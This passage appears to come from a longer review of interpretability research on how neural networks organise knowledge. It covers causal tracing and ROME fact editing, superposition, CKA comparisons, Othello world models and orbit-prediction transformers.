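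Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's representation *fractured*, because it handles one regularity in disconnected pieces, and *entangled*, because things that should be independent affect each other. They argue that this matters for learning because a network learns by changing its weights. A network with one weight for the height of the mouth should learn a second skull more easily.

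The disorder remained when the researchers looked at combinations of neurons and moved the weights in random directions, which suggests it wasn't an effect of looking at single neurons. They found the same contrast for two other Picbreeder images. They can't yet tell what causes the contrast, because the networks' histories differ in several ways. Picbreeder's networks started small and grew, visitors had no fixed target, and symmetry appeared in the skull's ancestors long before the skull did.

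It is also unclear how far the result applies to large models. Treating symmetry as a general rule does little to help a network that learns only one image, but a language model is trained on many examples of most regularities. Kumar and colleagues leave open whether more examples would unify a fractured representation.

Kumar and colleagues' evidence about language models comes mostly from outputs. GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in three out of three trials, but got the total wrong every time for 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese. They regard this as clear evidence that GPT-3 used different algorithms for the two sums. But a single adding routine would also fail if it received the wrong numbers when the question was about animals. GPT-4 gets both sums right, but this doesn't show that it has only one routine.

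Researchers can't view a whole language model this way, so they ask narrower questions about its organisation: where it holds a piece of knowledge, whether the units of that knowledge are single neurons or combinations of them, how its representations are arranged relative to one another (their geometry), and whether different tasks draw on the same knowledge.

### Where a model holds a fact

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) investigated where GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, recalls facts such as which city the Space Needle is in. Their method, *causal tracing*, is a denoising form of activation patching that needs no second prompt. They added random noise to the tokens for "The Space Needle" in the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", which made the model much less likely to predict "Seattle". They then restored one clean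 activation at a time and measured how far the probability of "Seattle" recovered.

Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the state at the last token of the subject's name recovered up to 8.7 points, with the peak at layer 15. Restoring only the MLP outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs. Meng and colleagues proposed that MLPs in the middle layers retrieve facts about a subject when the model processes the last token of its name, and that attention later copies the result to the end of the prompt.

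They then tried to change facts at that point. Their method, ROME (rank-one model editing), treats the second weight matrix $W$ of an MLP as a memory. A vector $k_*$ that identifies the Space Needle goes in, and a vector with information about it comes out. The researchers search for an output $v_*$ that would make the model answer "Paris", and change the matrix to

$$\hat W = W+\frac{(v_*-Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}$$

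Multiplying $\hat W$ by $k_*$ gives exactly $v_*$. The matrix $C$ summarises the inputs that this MLP receives on ordinary text, and including it keeps the effect on other inputs small. In a test on 10,000 facts, the edited model gave the new answer 99.8% of the time.

This success is weaker evidence than it seems that the MLP held the fact. If edits work by changing a fact where it is stored, they should work best in the layers where tracing finds it. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, using 652 facts known to GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. Researchers usually edit layers 4 to 9, but tracing placed many of the facts in other layers, such as 1 to 3 or 16 to 20. Yet edits at layer 6 achieved, on average, 99% of the greatest possible increase in the new answer's probability. At that layer, the correlation between the tracing effect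 and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero.

The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%. This is partly because ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to predict. But if an edit works at almost any layer, its success at layer 6 doesn't show that the model stored the fact there.

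Tracing finds activations that carry enough information to restore the right answer, whereas an edit only has to add a strong enough signal for the new answer at some point in the computation, wherever the old answer came from. Hase and colleagues also tried an editing task designed to resemble tracing, in which the edit had to recover the right answer after noise was added to the name. Tracing results did predict success on this task to some extent, but the choice of layer still predicted it much better.

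Researchers have since applied ROME to other architectures. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) describes edits to three kinds of matrix in Mamba, a language model that doesn't use attention. ROME can be adapted because any matrix can serve as a memory that turns input vectors into chosen outputs. This is another reason why a successful edit doesn't prove that the edited matrix originally stored the fact.

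### Single neurons or combinations

Many neurons seem to respond to unrelated things, which makes it hard to describe what a model knows one neuron at a time. Anthropic described a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons *polysemantic*. A common explanation is *superposition*, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons.

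For example, two neurons can hold three concepts if the network represents them by the directions

$$(1,\,0),\qquad \left(-\tfrac12,\,\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right),\qquad \left(-\tfrac12,\,-\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right)$$

which are 120 degrees apart. If only the first concept is present, measuring the activation along the three directions gives 1, −½ and −½. A later layer that ignores negative values detects the right concept. If the first two are present together, the values are ½, ½ and −1, so the layer detects both but at half strength. If all three are present, the activations cancel out and the layer detects nothing. Superposition therefore works best when few concepts are present at once.

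*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) derives how many concepts a given number of neurons can hold if the network stores each one as a direction and later layers read it with a weighted sum. The result suggests such a scheme could support rich behaviour, but it can't show that trained models use it.

The forum post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* explains that a polysemantic neuron isn't proof of superposition either. Suppose two neurons represent two concepts by the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1). Both neurons respond to both concepts, but this isn't superposition, because there are no more concepts than neurons and the two directions don't interfere with each other.

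Cammarata offers a different explanation as a working hypothesis. He suggests that most neurons have one main function and gain related ones during training. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then detected "diy", and later also responded to "do it yourself", which contains neither sequence. Someone who saw the neuron only after training might think its functions were unrelated.

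His evidence includes new versions of InceptionV1, an image model from 2014 that supplied many of the early examples. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer were easy to interpret. When he changed the design but kept the size and training data the same, 99–100% were. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Superposition predicts that a smaller network will pack more unrelated concepts together, but he found that its neurons covered broader categories, such as cars in general rather than particular kinds of car.

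Cammarata estimates from preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B that about 90% of neuron poles (a neuron's positive or negative side) have one main job. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. In 2023, an OpenAI project that he started found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. Both the models and the tools have changed since then, so the figures aren't directly comparable. As he acknowledges, his new figures also depend on what counts as one job and on how many weak activations the audit includes.

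Those weak activations matter because they could reflect superposition. A neuron might respond strongly to one concept while its weaker responses, combined with those of other neurons, represent several more. It would also help to know how many neurons would count as interpretable under the same audit in a network with random weights, since sparse autoencoders find interpretable features even there.

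Other studies support the view that combinations of neurons can be useful units. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) reports using sparse autoencoders to find curve detectors that fill gaps between those visible in individual neurons, and to split some polysemantic neurons into simpler features. These features come from the early layers, so Cammarata's point that the original design spoiled the later layers doesn't explain them. But a detector for an intermediate angle may just be a blend of two neighbouring neurons, in which case these related neurons would simply be representing the angle jointly.

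*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) tests the idea that models build their representations from a fixed set of features. A larger autoencoder often replaces a broad feature with several narrow ones. If the broad feature is one of the model's building blocks, it should reappear in an even larger autoencoder. The paper reports cases of this, using autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 features on two models that turn texts into vectors. This is evidence for stable directions, but only in vectors that represent whole texts, so it doesn't show what individual neurons inside a model do.

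Both sides could therefore be partly right. The residual stream has far fewer dimensions than the model has neurons, so the directions in which neurons write to it can't all be independent. Concepts may overlap there even if each neuron is easy to interpret.

Researchers can test whether a network uses single neurons or combinations of them in a particular case by checking what later layers take as input. One of the best-known examples of superposition was a car feature in InceptionV1 that seemed to spread into several dog neurons. Cammarata, who helped find it, now says that no later neuron combines those dog neurons to recover the car feature. If so, the network does not use that combination as a unit. If changing a combination altered the output in a way that its separate neurons couldn't explain, that would be evidence that the network does use the combination as a unit.

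### Comparing the geometry of two models

Researchers often want to know whether two models organise the same things in a similar way, even if their neurons don't match one to one. In *representational similarity analysis*, they run both models on the same inputs and measure how far apart each model's activations are for every pair of inputs. They then correlate the two lists of distances.

*Linear centred kernel alignment* (CKA) compares the activations through a formula. Let $X$ and $Y$ hold the two models' activations, with one row per input and one column per neuron, after subtracting each column's average. Then

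$$\text{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\lVert Y^\top X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\;\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The result lies between 0 and 1, and rotating all the activations or multiplying them by the same number doesn't change it.

Suppose three small networks process four kinds of addition problem:

| Problem | Network A | Network B | Network C |
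|---|---|---|---|
| Carry, even answer | (1, 1) | (2, 0) | 1 |
| Carry, odd answer | (1, −1) | (0, 2) | −1 |
| No carry, even answer | (−1, 1) | (0, −2) | 1 |
| No carry, odd answer | (−1, −1) | (−2, 0) | −1 |

Network A has one neuron for the carry and one for whether the answer is even. No neuron in B matches either of them, but every distance in B is √2 times the corresponding distance in A, so CKA and distance correlation both give a perfect score of 1. Network C represents only whether the answer is even and nothing about the carry, but compared with A it still gets a CKA of 0.71 and a distance correlation of 0.5.

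The scores can be even more misleading when one property produces larger activations than another. If A's carry neuron took the values 0.1 and −0.1 instead of 1 and −1, A's CKA with C would be above 0.999. Yet A's next layer could multiply the carry signal by ten and use it, while C has no carry signal to amplify.

Low scores can also mislead. *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (Longon, Klindt and Khosla, 2025) examines whether superposition distorts such comparisons. For example, two networks might each represent a cat, a dog, a car and a boat with two neurons. One uses opposite directions for cat and dog, and for car and boat. The other uses them for cat and car, and for dog and boat. Each network can tell all four apart, but the distances between activations in one have a correlation of −0.5 with those in the other, and the CKA is 0.5. Separating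 the features before comparing the networks would show that they represent the same things.

Two models can have identical activations in a layer and use them differently. If we copied network A and set the next layer's weights for the carry to zero, both measures would still give a perfect score for this layer, but only the original's answers would depend on the carry. To show that two models use their activations similarly, researchers need to make the same intervention in both and compare the effects.

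### A board inside a game-playing model

A model could use a representation of the situation behind a text for many tasks. Researchers call such a representation a *world model* and have often looked for one in models trained on the board game Othello. Players take turns placing black or white discs on an 8 × 8 board, and each move must trap some of the opponent's discs, which then change colour.

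Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer on lists of moves from 20 million random games of Othello. The model was not given the board or the rules, but 99.99% of its top predictions were legal moves. Memorising games can't explain this, because a second model, trained without any games that began with one of the four possible opening moves, also predicted legal moves almost perfectly in games it had not seen.

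Linear probes got more than 20% of squares wrong. Probes with an extra layer got as few as 1.7% wrong, compared with about 26% for a network with random weights. To test whether the model used this information about the board, the researchers altered its activations until the probe's output showed a different disc on one square. The model's predicted moves then had an average of 0.12 errors when compared with the legal moves on the altered board, whereas its unaltered predictions would have had 2.68. The method worked even for boards that no legal game could produce.

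*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) showed that the linear probes had failed because of their labels. The model represents each disc as "mine" or "yours" from the point of view of the player about to move, not as black or white. Black is "mine" on odd moves and "yours" on even ones, so a weighted sum can't convert one format into the other. With the new labels, a linear probe classified 99.6% of squares correctly. Adding one of the probe's directions to the activations changed the predicted moves about as effectively as the original method.

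Later in a game, however, the model often found all the legal moves before the layer where probes could read the whole board correctly. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the model has a simpler method for positions with few empty squares. Changing the board representation still changed the model's moves in such positions, so it may use the board representation as well.

### Orbits without Newton's laws

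The Othello experiments show that a model uses an internal representation of the board for the task it learned. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a model that has learned one task applies the same underlying knowledge to new ones. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions were almost perfect ($R^2$ above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect).

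Newton's laws let us calculate where the planets will go from the bodies' masses, relative positions and relative velocities, which together make up the *state*. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the model on 100 small sets of examples, each for a different simple function of the state. A model that organises its knowledge around the state should then make similar predictions for orbits in similar states. But this model often made similar predictions for orbits in very different states and different predictions for orbits in similar ones.

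They also fine-tuned it to predict the force on each planet in our solar system, giving it 1% of the true forces as examples, but it predicted the rest poorly. In a larger test, they used a program to search for a formula that fitted its predicted forces. The program found a different nonsensical law for each of five samples of solar systems, such as a force that depends only on $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, where $m_1$ is a mass. When they ran the program on the predictions of a comparison model that had received the true state, it recovered Newton's law every time.

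The five formulas don't show that the transformer contains five laws, since a formula fitted to poor predictions may mostly describe the errors in those predictions. A planet's own mass also affects the force on it but has almost no effect on its orbit, so a model that sees only positions can't infer that mass, and the test might seem unfair. Vafa and colleagues partly dealt with this by giving the model two of the true forces from each test orbit. They also trained a version on pairs of bodies with similar masses, and it did no better.

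In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) trace the failure to design choices. The original model received each coordinate as one of 7,000 tokens, so it had to learn which tokens stood for neighbouring positions, and it learned this only roughly. Liu and colleagues gave their models continuous coordinates instead and added noise to the inputs during training to stop errors from accumulating.

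They then varied how many past positions the model could see. With 100 positions, linear probes could read the shape of the orbit's ellipse almost perfectly ($R^2$ of about 0.998) but the force less well (about 0.9). With only two, the probes could read the force almost perfectly (about 0.999) but the ellipse less well (about 0.9). Liu and colleagues conclude that the 100-position model works like Kepler, who described the shapes of orbits, and the two-position model like Newton, who explained them by forces. The Keplerian model made better long-range predictions than the Newtonian one.

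This is good evidence that the design affects what a model represents. It doesn't show that the second model would pass Vafa and colleagues' test, because Liu and colleagues used probes and didn't test whether the model applies the force to new tasks. The strength of the sun's gravity was also the same in all their simulations, so the model never had to learn how the force depends on mass.

### Why probes and transfer tests can disagree

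Vafa and colleagues also applied their test to Othello. They gave models sets of 100 examples in which each board had a random label, 0 or 1, and checked whether the models gave the same label to different move sequences that led to the same board. On this measure, where 1 is perfect, the transformer trained on Othello scored 0.703 and one that started with random weights scored 0.708. The trained model was also worse at treating different boards differently (0.624 against 0.843). These results seem to contradict the earlier evidence that such models represent the board.

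The amount of data explains part of the conflict. Nanda and colleagues' probes needed about 100,000 training examples, whereas each transfer test provided 100. With only 100 examples, the model will tend to learn the distinctions that are easiest to draw from its activations. Those may not include the state of the board, even if a well-trained probe can find it.

A model may also group boards in a way that suits its original task. For example, if a counter on a line of five squares can move left, move right or stay where it is, all three moves are legal from each of the middle squares, so a model that only predicts legal moves has less need to tell those squares apart. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned models to predict the Othello board, the models often got discs wrong but produced a board with exactly the right set of legal moves. Across several kinds of model, those that did better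 on the transfer test also learned new tasks about the board better, such as judging which colour has more discs.

The two groups' models also differed. Vafa and colleagues found, by one measure, that their Othello models' top predictions were legal about 90% of the time, so these models may have represented the board less accurately than Li and colleagues' did. The transfer test also used only positions from the first ten moves, all reached by playing the same moves in different orders, while the earlier studies covered whole games.

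Sometimes a model represents the current state well but predicts wrongly how it will change. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, show this with a simulated pole balanced on a cart. They kept the representation of the current state exact but added errors to the predictions used for planning. A probe could still read the state perfectly, but performance on the task fell. To detect such errors, they have a model predict its own internal state several steps ahead, then compare the prediction with the state it computes from what actually happened.

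A system can perform well despite having the same fault. TD-MPC2, which learns to control simulated machines, did well on two tasks using images as input even though its predicted internal states were badly wrong. Its performance dropped sharply when it had to plan with those predictions alone, without the parts trained to estimate rewards and choose actions.

An intervention can test more directly whether two tasks share a representation. Researchers could fine-tune an Othello model to report which colour has more discs, then change one disc in its internal board from "yours" to "mine". If both tasks use that board, the legal moves and the disc count should change together. If only the legal moves change, the model must be counting the discs another way, even if a probe can read the board during both tasks.
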